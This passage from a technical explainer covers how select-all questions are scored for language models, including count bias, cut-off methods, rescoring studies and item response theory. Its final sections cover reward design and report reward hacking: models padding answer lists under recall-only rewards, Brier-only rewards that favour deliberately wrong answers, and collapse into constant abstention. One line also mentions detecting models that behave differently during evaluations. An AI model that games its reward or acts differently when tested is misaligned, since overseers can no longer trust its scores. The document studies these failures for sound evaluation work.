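Xu and colleagues blame training, because select-all items are rare in the datasets developers use and models carry over habits from single-answer questions. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* supports this with experiments on Llama 3 models. The share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of such examples in the prompt. The models' probabilities also looked much the same whether they were about to stop or add another label, which gives little evidence that the models deliberately decided to stop.

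The prompt can also encourage single answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited cybersecurity tests and found that eight of ten models often gave one letter when several were right, at a median rate of 26%. They attribute this to a conflict between the prompt and the questions. But better wording may not be enough for weaker models. Ling and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt on their older models, and none correctly answered more than 5.3% of the questions with several right answers.

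Caution is another possible explanation. Suppose a question has 15 options, five of them right. A model assigns a probability of 1 to three of the right options and 0.17 to each of the other options. If it treats the options as independent, its best answer under both exact match and per-option credit is just those three. The model then has perfect precision but selects two options too few and fails on exact match, much like Llama 3.1 70B. If it answers as if wrong selections lose marks, it should be even more cautious.

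This explanation fits the larger shortfalls in biomedicine and law, where questions had up to 15 options. It also fits the finding that models fell further short as the number of right options rose, because anyone unsure how many options are right will tend to select too few when unusually many are.

A test on which most options are right can help to distinguish habit from caution. In *TCMQA*, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) tested small and mid-sized models on Chinese licensing exams for traditional medicine. The exams include 2,386 questions with several right answers, with an average of 3.5 right options out of five. A calibrated test-taker who knew this average but nothing about medicine would give each option a 0.7 probability of being right and select all five.

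| Model | Exact match, one right answer | Exact match, several right answers | Options selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.5% | 55.0% | 3.40 | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.1% | 44.3% | 3.84 | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 53.8% | 4.9% | 1.84 | 81.3% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.0% | 18.1% | 3.82 | 76.3% | 83.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27.3% | 12.1% | 3.61 | 74.2% | 77.2% |
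| Gemma 3 270M | 20.2% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 69.0% | 20.2% |

Qwen3.5-2B beat Gemma 3 12B on single-answer questions but did much worse on questions with several right answers, where it selected only 1.84 options on average. This looks like a habit of selecting few options. Caution could explain it only if the model greatly underestimated the number of right options or answered as if wrong selections carried a heavy penalty. Such an underestimate is possible, since 94% of the exam questions have one right answer.

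OLMo 2 13B has a different problem, which is mainly a lack of knowledge. It selected about the right number of options, but its precision was only 4 percentage points above the 70% that random selection would achieve. The 69% precision of Gemma 3 270M isn't a sign of careful answering either, because random selection would do about as well.

All the models in this study have fewer than 15 billion parameters and had to answer within 16 tokens, too few for written reasoning. Larger models can also select too few options, as some did on INS-ActBench in 2026. Neither SATA-BENCH nor TCMQA varied a stated scoring rule. The zero-penalty prompt from the previous section would test caution more directly, because a model that selects few options due to an assumed penalty should select many more when told there is none. If it doesn't, the cause may be habit or a failure to apply the rule.

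### Good rankings and poor cut-offs

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, measured ranking and selection separately. The study covers three "decision models", which return a probability for each listed option instead of text: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. In one of its three datasets, HotpotQA, a model usually sees ten passages and must find the two that support the answer to a question. The October 2026 results for this dataset were:

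| Model | Both right passages ranked above all others | Exact match, best cut-off on the list | Exact match, best cut-off on separate yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 82% | 62% | 29% |
| Liquid d1 | 85% | 64% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 70% | 49% | 27% |

A program that always chose the two highest-ranked passages would match the key about as often as the first column shows. Knowing how many passages are correct therefore raises the match rate by about 20 percentage points here, even over the best cut-off chosen using the answer key.

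No single cut-off works well because each model's probabilities must add up to 1, and the models divide that total unevenly. For example, one question about which of two tennis players is older requires both passages that give their birth dates, but all three models gave one passage a probability above 0.90 and the other below 0.10. When Munot showed the models five identical copies of a right option, the highest and lowest probabilities still differed by 17 to 79 percentage points on average, depending on the model and dataset.

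Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option avoids the shared total, but it gave worse results in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The models also ranked the options less accurately, perhaps because they could no longer compare the options with each other.

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of getting models to consider each option. The first was a prompt, inspired by the survey research described earlier, that told the model to evaluate the options one by one. Models still selected too few options, and exact match didn't rise.

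The second was a separate yes-or-no query for each option, which changed the results a great deal but did not always improve them. Phi-3 7B's exact match was 25.5%, compared with 3.0% when the team applied a fixed cut-off to the letter probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered yes so often that it selected 90% of the correct options but matched the full answer key on only 0.1% of questions. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias towards "No" in all the models it tested. A tester who uses separate questions should therefore check how often each model answers yes before treating the answers as its judgement of each option.

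### Choice Funnel

Xu's team also developed a method called Choice Funnel, which selects options one at a time:

1. Show the model the question and read the probability of each option letter as the first token of the answer. Divide each probability by the model's general preference for that letter, estimated by reordering the options on a sample of questions.
2. Select the option with the highest adjusted probability. If that probability is above 0.9, stop.
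3. Remove the selected option and reletter the rest. After the first selection, add "None of the above" to the list.
4. Repeat until the model prefers "None of the above" or no options remain.

The 0.9 rule relies on the correct options sharing the probability, so none should get very much while several remain, but the last one should get nearly all of it. The algorithm and the explanation of why it works both support stopping when the probability rises above the threshold, although one sentence of the paper describes the method as stopping when the probability falls below it.

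Across five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Choice Funnel achieved an average exact match of 23.5%, compared with 18.9% for separate yes-or-no queries. It also needed 64% fewer model runs. The paper reports the gain as about 30%, which is the average of the five relative improvements. The number of options selected was still off by 1.4 to 1.7 on average, so the method reduced count bias but did not remove it.

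Under the 0.9 rule, a model that gives its first choice a probability above 0.9 stops after one option, which is always wrong on a test where every question has at least two right answers. Dropping the rule left Phi-3's exact match almost unchanged and raised its recall from 70% to 86%, but it lowered Bloomz's exact match from 20% to 12%. Because the effect differs between models, developers would need to test the stopping rule on each one. The method also requires access to token probabilities.

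### How to separate knowledge from the cut-off

Two invented models answer 100 questions with five options each. On every question, both give the options beliefs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. These beliefs are calibrated and independent, so the keys contain 230 right options in total, or 2.3 per question. The models differ only in their thresholds for selecting an option. The cautious one selects options above 0.8, and the eager one selects those above 0.3.

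| Cut-off | Options selected per question | Hits | Wrong selections | Exact match | Per-option credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (cautious model) | 1 | 90 | 10 | 12% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 160 | 40 | 27% | 0.78 |
| 0.3 (eager model) | 3 | 200 | 100 | 18% | 0.74 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 220 | 180 | 5% | 0.62 |
| 0 | 5 | 230 | 270 | 1% | 0.46 |

Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the eager model knows more. A tester can find the real difference in four steps.

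**Comparing the number of selections with the size of the key can help identify a poor cut-off.** The cautious model selects 1 option per question and the eager one selects 3, while the average key contains 2.3. This suggests that both cut-offs are poor, but the number of selections doesn't have to equal the size of the key. The cut-off with the highest exact match selects only 2.

**Asking for the probability of each option separately** uses the query without a scoring rule from the previous section. Here, both models report the same probabilities. If a model had often selected one option but left out another it rated as more likely, its problem would be more than a badly placed cut-off.

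**Plotting hits against wrong selections as the cut-off moves gives a curve for each model.** Each row of the table is one point. The two models share a curve, but the cautious one is at 90 hits and 10 wrong selections and the eager one is at 200 and 100. A less knowledgeable model would have a lower curve. A model that selected 200 options at random, for instance, would get about 92 hits and 108 wrong selections, while these models could get 160 and 40.

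The tester refits the cut-off by picking the one with the best exact match on one set of questions, then scores it on another set, because a cut-off chosen and scored on the same questions could look good by luck. Both models should then get about 27% exact match. The poor cut-off had lowered the cautious model's score by 15 percentage points and the eager model's by 9.

As with the F1 cut-off, only the order of the probabilities matters for refitting. Refitting can fail when probabilities aren't comparable between questions, as with Munot's decision models. The tester can then take as many of the highest-ranked options as there are correct answers and check how often they match the key. This measures the ranking alone, but it uses the number of correct answers, which the model didn't have, so the tester should report the result alongside the original score.

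## Scoring the same test under several rules

A tester can find out how much a result depends on the scoring rule by rescoring the test or rerunning it. Rescoring applies a new rule to existing answers, so it shows only the effect of the arithmetic. Rerunning gives the test again with the new rule in the prompt, so it also captures any change in how the test-taker answers.

In the dog-food example, the best answer under per-option credit is chocolate and grapes, with an expected score of 0.77. Rescoring that answer under the stricter "half credit, zero after an error" rule lowers the expected score to 0.44. A test-taker who knows the stricter rule before answering would select only chocolate, for an expected score of 0.50.

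Rerunning the test on a language model under a new scoring rule also changes the wording of the prompt, which can affect the answers more than the rule does. The rerun therefore needs a control, such as a prompt that states the original rule in different words.

Average scores are the easiest to compare, but they are not very informative. For example, doubling every score and subtracting 1 changes the average but leaves the models' relative standing the same. It is more useful to compare whether the rules rank test-takers in the same order, how reliable the scores are (whether a different set of similar questions would give similar results), and how precisely the scores measure ability.

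### Forty-one rules for the same dental answers

The largest rescoring study of these formats used examinations from the dental school in Göttingen, Germany. Kanzow and colleagues took 1,931 answers to 48 Pick-N items, which announce the number of right options, and 828 answers to 18 multiple true-false items. They collected 41 rules from the literature and applied all but one, which works only with four options. Five of the rules show the range:

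| Rule | Pick-N | Multiple true-false |
|---|---|---|
| Dichotomized MTF | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Per-option credit | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Plus/minus on every option | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact match | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Guessing Penalty | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Part of this range comes only from differences in scale. The averages and standard deviations for Guessing Penalty are what exact match would give if every imperfect answer lost a point (for the average, 2 × 0.512 − 1 = 0.024). The plus/minus score is likewise twice the per-option credit, minus 1. Neither rescaling can change the order of students who answered the same questions.

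Switching from exact match to per-option credit affects some item formats more than others. Students scored 24 percentage points higher on Pick-N items than on true-false items under exact match, but only 4 points higher under per-option credit. In a Pick-N item, a wrong selection usually replaces a right one, so a single confusion produces two mistakes. Per-option credit deducts for both, whereas exact match gives zero for one mistake or two. The items covered different topics, so neither gap shows which format is harder.

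The scoring rule also changes how accurate a student must be to reach the pass mark, which was 60% at Göttingen. On an item with five true-false statements, a student can reach 0.6 with two mistakes under per-option credit, with one mistake under the plus/minus rule, and only with a perfect answer under exact match.

Flaws in the questions mattered more under some rules than others. Half of the true-false items contained a cue, such as a correct statement that was longer than the rest. Cues multiplied the odds of reaching 0.6 by 2.3 under rules that required a perfect answer and by 5.4 under many rules that allowed one mistake.

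Kanzow and colleagues had no record of which student gave which answers, so they could not check whether the rules changed students' ranking.

### From a score to a level of knowledge

One way to compare scores under different rules is to work out what level of knowledge would produce each one. Schmidt and colleagues reviewed the rules for multiple true-false items with this in mind, to help examiners set suitable pass marks, and later did the same for Pick-N items.

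A simple version of the calculation assumes that a student knows a share t of the statements and guesses the rest by tossing a coin. The student then judges a share (1 + t)/2 rightly. For an item with five statements, the expected scores are:

| Share of statements known | Per-option credit | Plus/minus on every option | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
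| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A student needs to know 20% of the statements to average 0.6 under per-option credit, 60% under the plus/minus rule and 81% under exact match. On questions with five options and one right answer, the figure is 50%.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate knowledge from average scores. Göttingen's true-false average of 0.86 under per-option credit corresponds to knowing 72% of the statements. The exact-match average of 0.51 corresponds to 75% if every item had five statements and 79% if every item had six. The two averages are 35 points apart, yet they imply similar levels of knowledge. The remaining difference is probably because students' errors clustered on some items, which raises the exact-match average.

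This conversion is only a rough guide for language models, because a model may routinely leave out options it is unsure about instead of guessing at random.

### Reliability and rank order

Research on students suggests that changing only the scoring rule often has little effect on reliability. Tsai and Suen (1993), in *A Brief Report on a Comparison of Six Scoring Methods*, found that average scores on multiple true-false items differed between rules even after they adjusted for scale. Reliability and discrimination (how well an item separates strong from weak students) did not differ significantly.

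Letting people express more of what they know seems to make scores more reliable. In *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) controlled how much partial information people had, and so knew what each score should be. Scores based on probabilities or on a ranking of the options were more reliable than right-or-wrong scores. A second experiment, with vocabulary questions, had the same result.

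In a psychometric comparison of partial-credit methods for select-all items, plus/minus and true/false scoring looked the most promising. True/false scoring is per-option credit, which ranks test-takers in the same order as plus/minus scoring that has no floor.

A second score is most useful when test-takers select too many options. *INPRESS*, a survey of 303 people about invasive pressure monitoring, scored the same answers with and without a penalty for wrong selections. On one question, the average score was 0.82 without the penalty and 0.16 with it. The spread of the scores implies that this question had a single right option, and that 82% of people selected it but only 16% did so without also selecting a wrong one.

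Rescoring usually leaves the overall ranking of language models much the same. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, reports both exact match and the Jaccard index, which gives partial credit. Partial credit raised scores by a median of 9 points on questions about one video and 18 points on questions about several. The rank correlation between the two scores was at least 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026) rescored stored answers about diagrams with F1 and with a Jaccard cut-off of 0.5, and its three main conditions kept their order.

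Two scoring rules can have a high rank correlation and still disagree about which model is best. With 31 models, reversing the order of the top five would still leave a correlation of 0.99. Partial credit has changed the top model on other tests. It put GPT-4.1 ahead of o3 on SATA-BENCH and Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-5.5 on INS-ActBench. Such changes are most likely when two models have similar scores but make different kinds of mistakes.

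### Running the test again under each rule

Students remember the questions, so comparing rules by rerunning a test is harder with them. *A comparison of multiple-choice test response modes and scoring methods* describes an experiment in an art appreciation course that randomly assigned seven methods to class sections of 35 to 40 students. With one section per method, a difference between methods could have come from a difference between classes, although all the sections first took a test under the usual rule. A language model can take every version of a test in separate sessions without remembering the others.

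*Check The Scoreboard* did this with 31 models and 1,000 single-answer questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Besides plain accuracy, the team tried six alternative schemes. It also ran controls that kept accuracy as the score but changed the presentation. The table shows how closely each ranking on ARC matched the ranking by accuracy:

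| Change to the test | Rank correlation with plain accuracy |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters for the options | 0.98 |
| Options in a different order | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 |
| Instructions in different words | 0.93 |
| Probabilities, scored with the Brier score | 0.86 |
| Repeated attempts until the answer is right | 0.86 |
| Elimination | 0.80 |
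| Elimination with a deduction for errors | 0.80 |

Negative marking and confidence-based marking changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. Some of the movement in every case is probably chance, because ARC is easy for these models and the team ran each condition only once. Only 14 questions in 1,000 separated the models tied for first from those tied for twelfth.

Elimination changed the ranking most. The model has to list every wrong option. Its score is the share of the wrong options it lists, or zero if it also lists the right answer. This is the rule "share found, zero after an error" from the section on partial credit, applied to the question "Which of these are wrong?"

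Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 of being right. Crossing out all but the first has an expected score of 0.5. Crossing out only the last two earns two-thirds of a point with probability 0.8, for an expected score of 0.53. The model should therefore keep two options, even though only one can be right.

Of the six schemes, elimination is most like a select-all item, because the model answers with a set of options and has to choose how many to include. The large change in ranking is a reason to doubt that accuracy on single-answer questions predicts select-all scores. The evidence is indirect, though, because under elimination the model can rely on exactly one option being right.

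When rankings disagree, a tester needs evidence from outside the test to decide which is more useful. The team compared its rankings with LLM Arena, where people vote for the model whose reply they prefer. For a subset of models on ARC, the correlation was 0.79 for plain accuracy and 0.86 for repeated attempts. Popularity is a questionable standard, though, for a test of dangerous knowledge or medical judgement. Repeated attempts also used a median of about 46,000 input tokens on SuperGPQA, compared with 1,600 for plain accuracy.

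### Real differences and format failures

A rerun often asks for answers in a new format, and a model that gets the format wrong can lose points for things it knows. Several ARC scores in *Check The Scoreboard* look like failures of this kind:

| Model | Plain accuracy | Negative marking | Brier-scored probabilities | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.885 | 0.908 | 0 | 0.142 |
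| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.863 | 0.940 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.966 | 0.953 | 0.483 | 0.904 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.904 |

Llama 3.1 70B scored zero when it had to give probabilities. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because a model that split its probability evenly among the options would have scored well above zero. GLM-4.6 lost about half of its points on the same task but did well on everything else, as would happen if half of its replies were unusable.

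Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.940 under negative marking, but its plain accuracy was only 86%. A score under negative marking can't be higher than the share of right answers, so 0.940 means the model answered at least 94% of questions correctly. The questions were the same, so something other than knowledge must have lowered the accuracy score. All the prompts required replies in JSON, a structured data format, so invalid JSON is one possible cause.

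On ARC, much of the evidence that Brier-scored probabilities measure a separate ability comes from the failure of one model, GLM-4.6. Without it, the rank correlation between accuracy and Brier-scored probabilities rises from 0.86 to about 0.92, almost the same as for reworded instructions.

Other changes look more like real differences in behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from joint first place to 18th under elimination, although it still earned 90% of the points. It may have kept wrong options or eliminated some right ones, and telling which would require its lists of eliminated options.

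On SuperGPQA, Command R7B came last in accuracy, at 15%, but 12th on the Brier score, which grades the probabilities a model gives to the options. Its score of 0.53 is close to what a model would earn by dividing its probability evenly among ten options, assuming the scale runs from 0 for certainty in a wrong answer to 1 for certainty in the right one. Many more accurate models scored lower, probably because they were overconfident. The Brier score is meant to penalise overconfidence, so the ranking is valid, but it is a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

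Testers can reduce format failures when they extract the answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses six text patterns to find the selected letter and sends any reply that matches none of them to a language model acting as a judge. If the judge can't find an answer either, the benchmark leaves the question out of the accuracy score and reports how many it left out.

Leaving out questions with unusable replies can inflate a model's score if those replies occur mainly on hard questions. A tester can bound the effect by calculating the score twice, counting all the missing answers as wrong and then as right. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* gives such bounds for a comparison in which 11 of 720 results were missing. These could change a score by at most 1.5 percentage points.

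A judge that rechecks only failed answers introduces a different bias, because its corrections can only raise the score. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper on short written answers about Indian financial regulation, the judge reviewed every answer in three of the task types, so it could also reject answers that the matching program had wrongly accepted.

### Item response theory

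An average score treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The information that a question gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the test-taker has a 50% chance of being right. If discrimination is equal, it takes about 13 questions that a model gets right 98% of the time to provide as much information as one that it gets right half of the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) builds a testing method on this principle, since a question that is too hard for a weak model may be informative about a strong one.

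In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a group of harder tasks still separates the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risks. An average over all tasks would dilute those gains with questions that nearly every model gets right.

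Exact match can make a select-all test look less saturated than it is. If one model judges 95% of options correctly and another 98%, and their errors are independent, their scores on five-option questions differ by 3 points under per-option credit and 13 points under exact match. But random variation from question to question is also more than four times as large under exact match, so a tester would need about the same number of questions under either rule to tell the models apart.

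Models of individual options can recover information that right-or-wrong scoring discards. Fei and colleagues fitted such a model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 single-answer questions. In its basic form, the probability of choosing option k is proportional to

e^(a_k θ + c_k),

where c_k is how attractive the option is to a model of average ability and a_k is how its appeal changes with ability. A wrong option that attracts moderately able models indicates partial knowledge, while one that attracts only the weakest indicates very little. Knowing which wrong option a model preferred doubled the average information per question. With 41 well-chosen questions, the team could largely reproduce the ranking from the full set, with a Kendall correlation (another measure of rank agreement) of 0.85.

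Select-all items could benefit more, because exact match gives zero to 31 of the 32 possible selections on a five-option item. *An Option-Based Partial Credit Item Response Model* tested several scores in simulations where the true abilities were known. A weighted form of per-option credit, in which some options count more than others, correlated best with ability.

One difficulty in applying these methods to select-all tests of language models is that options in the same question often depend on the same piece of knowledge. Treating each option as a separate question would therefore make the ability estimates look more precise than they are.

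The other problem is that difficulty estimates from students may not apply to language models. On the Vietnamese exams in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, a model's mark was almost unrelated to how hard the exam had been for the students who sat it. Testers therefore need answers from many language models to estimate difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. It also used the fitted statistical model to look for unexpected answer patterns, which can reveal that a language model behaves differently during evaluations or that a provider has changed the model behind its service. The same check might help find format failures on select-all tests.

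### What to publish with a score

Readers can't assume a standard rule, because practice varies even within one profession and country. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations* found that German dental schools variously used exact match, half credit and per-option credit, and that none used negative marks. A published score should therefore come with enough detail for readers to recalculate it:

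- **Raw selections:** the full reply to each question, the letters extracted from it, the order of the options and the key. Refusals and unusable replies need their own labels, so that nobody mistakes them for empty selections.
- **The prompt:** the exact wording, including any stated rule and anything it reveals about the number of right options. "Select at least two" and "select all that apply" are different tests.
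- **The rule:** the formula, any floor, the treatment of blanks and of questions with no right options, and whether the score is an average over questions or comes from totals.
- **The chance level:** what a guesser would score with the information in the prompt, and what a blank answer or selecting everything would score.
- **At least two scores:** preferably exact match and per-option credit.

*Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* reports a random baseline of 4.47% on one set of questions, for a guesser who knows how many options to select. The benchmark also rescales its scores with the formula

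(score − chance)/(1 − chance),

so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score remains 1. This makes it easier to compare questions with different numbers of options, but it does not make scoring rules interchangeable. Göttingen's true-false averages become 0.72 under per-option credit and about 0.50 under exact match.

Exact match and per-option credit are a useful pair because together they show how wrong the failed answers were. If every question has n options, the average number of mistakes in an imperfect answer is

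n × (1 − per-option credit)/(1 − exact match).

With five options, a model that scores 0.90 on per-option accuracy and 0.60 on exact match averages 1.25 mistakes per imperfect answer, so most of those answers are nearly right. A model that scores 0.70 and 0.60 averages 3.75, so it usually gets either everything or very little right. Neither score distinguishes omissions from wrong selections, which is one reason to publish the model's selections too.

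Developers often can't publish the questions or answers from a test of dangerous knowledge, but they can report the number of options, right selections, wrong selections and omissions for each question. Those counts are enough to calculate the score under every rule in the section on partial credit without revealing which statements are true.

Testers should choose the main score before they see the results. Otherwise, they could calculate several scores and report the most flattering one. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* kept its original score as the main result and labelled the more lenient ones as later checks.

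## Using the score as a training reward

When developers use a score as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question several times. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the average for that question and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the dog-food question, where the key is {A, B, C}. The table shows what each attempt earns under three rules, with the distance from the average in brackets:

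| Sampled answer | Per-option credit | Exact match | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.75) | 1 (+0.33) |
| {A, B} | 0.8 (+0.05) | 0 (−0.25) | 0.67 (0) |
| {A, B, D} | 0.6 (−0.15) | 0 (−0.25) | 0.67 (0) |
| {A} | 0.6 (−0.15) | 0 (−0.25) | 0.33 (−0.33) |

Exact match discourages answering {A, B} as much as answering {A}. Share found gives credit for right options only, so it doesn't discourage adding carrots to {A, B}.

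If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often under exact match when a model is weak. On a question with five options, and so 31 non-empty selections, eight blind guesses would all be wrong 77% of the time. With ten options, they would all be wrong 99% of the time. Partial credit gives such a model something to learn from. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about images by writing small programs whose steps return sets. Changing the reward from the Jaccard index to an all-or-nothing match lowered the paper's "PA" score by about 10%.

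### What each reward favours in the long run

A model trained on the dog question alone would soon learn the key under almost any rule. The rule's incentives matter when the model trains on thousands of questions for which, like the example test-taker, it has calibrated beliefs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1. Training then favours the best answers worked out earlier, which are all five foods under share found, {A, B} under exact match and {A, B, C} under F1. If exact match also gives half a point for declining to answer, training favours declining, because the most probable key has a 25% chance of being right.

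Under exact match, the model can improve its score without learning anything. If it initially gives each possible key with the probability it assigns to that key being right, it scores 0.13 on average. Always answering {A, B} raises this to 0.25. A tester who then samples the model repeatedly will get the same selection every time and can no longer infer the model's uncertainty from how its answers vary.

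Using F1 as the reward makes the model include macadamia nuts every time, although such options are right only 45% of the time. The F1 cut-off for including an option is lower for weaker models, so training on harder questions should teach the model to hedge more.

These are the best answers in theory, but training may not reach them. Several of the experiments below trained models to return a set or list, which is the closest available evidence because none of them used lettered select-all items.

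### Models that learned to list too much

The prediction for share found has good support. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions by calling tools from a pool of 137. A program compared the calls with a reference list that averaged 3.15 calls per question. When the reward counted only share found (recall), the model made 98% of the calls on the list, but only 20% of its calls were right, so it made about five times as many as it needed. Models trained with an F1 reward made 3.06 to 3.16 calls per question.

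This result doesn't rule out hedging under F1, because the team's best models had almost nothing to gain from doubtful calls. They reached an F1 of about 96% for choosing tools, which puts the cut-off at half of that, about 0.48.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model that names the emotions in a video. The reward ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and raised the chance of a match. As a result, the model produced long lists, and the developers added a length penalty. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) instead combines precision and recall in a weighted F1, so that high recall can't make up for very low precision.

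A model can learn to pad its answers even when the answer key has no errors. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model a request with ten features and a security program's decision to block or allow it. The model had to name a set of features that forced the decision, with no unnecessary ones. It could run up to 30 tests before answering, and a program checked its answer exactly. The model padded its sets when the reward put more weight on including enough features than on leaving out unnecessary ones.

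The task resembles a select-all item with ten options, although about half of the requests had more than one acceptable answer. Changing the reward to favour exact answers didn't solve the problem. After 25 training steps, accuracy on new requests had risen by 3 percentage points, well within what chance could produce. Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't usefully train their best model this way because it already earned nearly the full reward on every attempt, leaving no differences between attempts to learn from.

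Fixing the number of answers removes the incentive to add extra ones. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 medical cases, each with one or more plausible diagnoses. The model had to name exactly three diagnoses, and its reward was the number it got right.

| Training and prompt | Right diagnoses per set of three | First diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
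| Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% |
| Trained for one answer, prompted for three | 0.67 | 42% |
| Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 42% |

The results also support the prediction that rewarding a single exact answer reduces variety. In 30 sampled responses to a case, the model trained to give one answer produced about four different diagnoses, while the model trained to give three produced about eight. However, the experiment can't show how a model learns to choose the number of answers, which is a large part of what makes select-all questions difficult.

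### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward accurate statements of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give one answer and its confidence q, and used the reward

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, which makes the honest report the best one.

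The Brier score alone would be a dangerous reward when the model chooses its own answer. An honest model with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence, it loses nothing. With the correctness term, the expected reward for an honest report is

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so a more probable answer always earns more.

A logarithmic reward can still favor deliberately wrong answers. If the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and its confidence is scored with the logarithmic loss, an honest answer beats a deliberately wrong one only when the model is at least about 65% sure. In a toy experiment by Damani and colleagues, accuracy fell to 0 under the logarithmic reward, compared with 34.4% under the Brier version. They also warn that rewarding calibration alone can produce deliberate errors, and describe earlier work by Stangel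 and colleagues that used a clipped logarithmic score without a correctness term.

For the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 reading questions adapted from HotpotQA, removing some or all of the necessary passages from two-thirds of them. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten bands by confidence.

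| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

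The Brier term greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. On the other six tests, training for correctness alone worsened calibration. Even the best model had a calibration error of 0.21 on those tests, so a developer couldn't safely apply a cut-off to its stated confidence on unfamiliar questions. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and adds a confidence estimate for the reasoning.

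Puri and colleagues extended the reward to several answers by averaging the Brier score over them. On the medical cases, the calibration error across all three diagnoses fell from 0.10 to 0.04, while the number of correct diagnoses hardly changed. On a harder set of questions with one right answer, the model's confidences tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its answer sets contained the right answer. If its confidences also added up to 1 on a select-all item, the model would be unable to report high probabilities for both chocolate and grapes.

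Select-all items have an advantage for this kind of training if the model must report a probability for every listed option. The examiner chooses the options, so the model can't make the task easier by choosing a bad answer. It can lower its Brier score only by learning more about the foods or reporting its existing beliefs more honestly. The correctness term would then be unnecessary. The term would still matter if the model gave one confidence for its whole selection, since it could select only rice and report zero confidence. This follows from the formulas, but the experiments above didn't test it, because they all used answers the model wrote itself.

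### Collapse into constant abstention

Many developers use a simpler reward that gives 1 for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Ideally, the model would learn to answer only when its probability of being right is above the break-even point. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can instead produce a model that abstains on every question.

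Suppose that k is 4 and a model has a 95% chance of being right on the easy half of the questions and a 10% chance on the hard half. Answering an easy question earns 0.75 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.5. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But if the model's tendency to answer is partly shared between questions, the large losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

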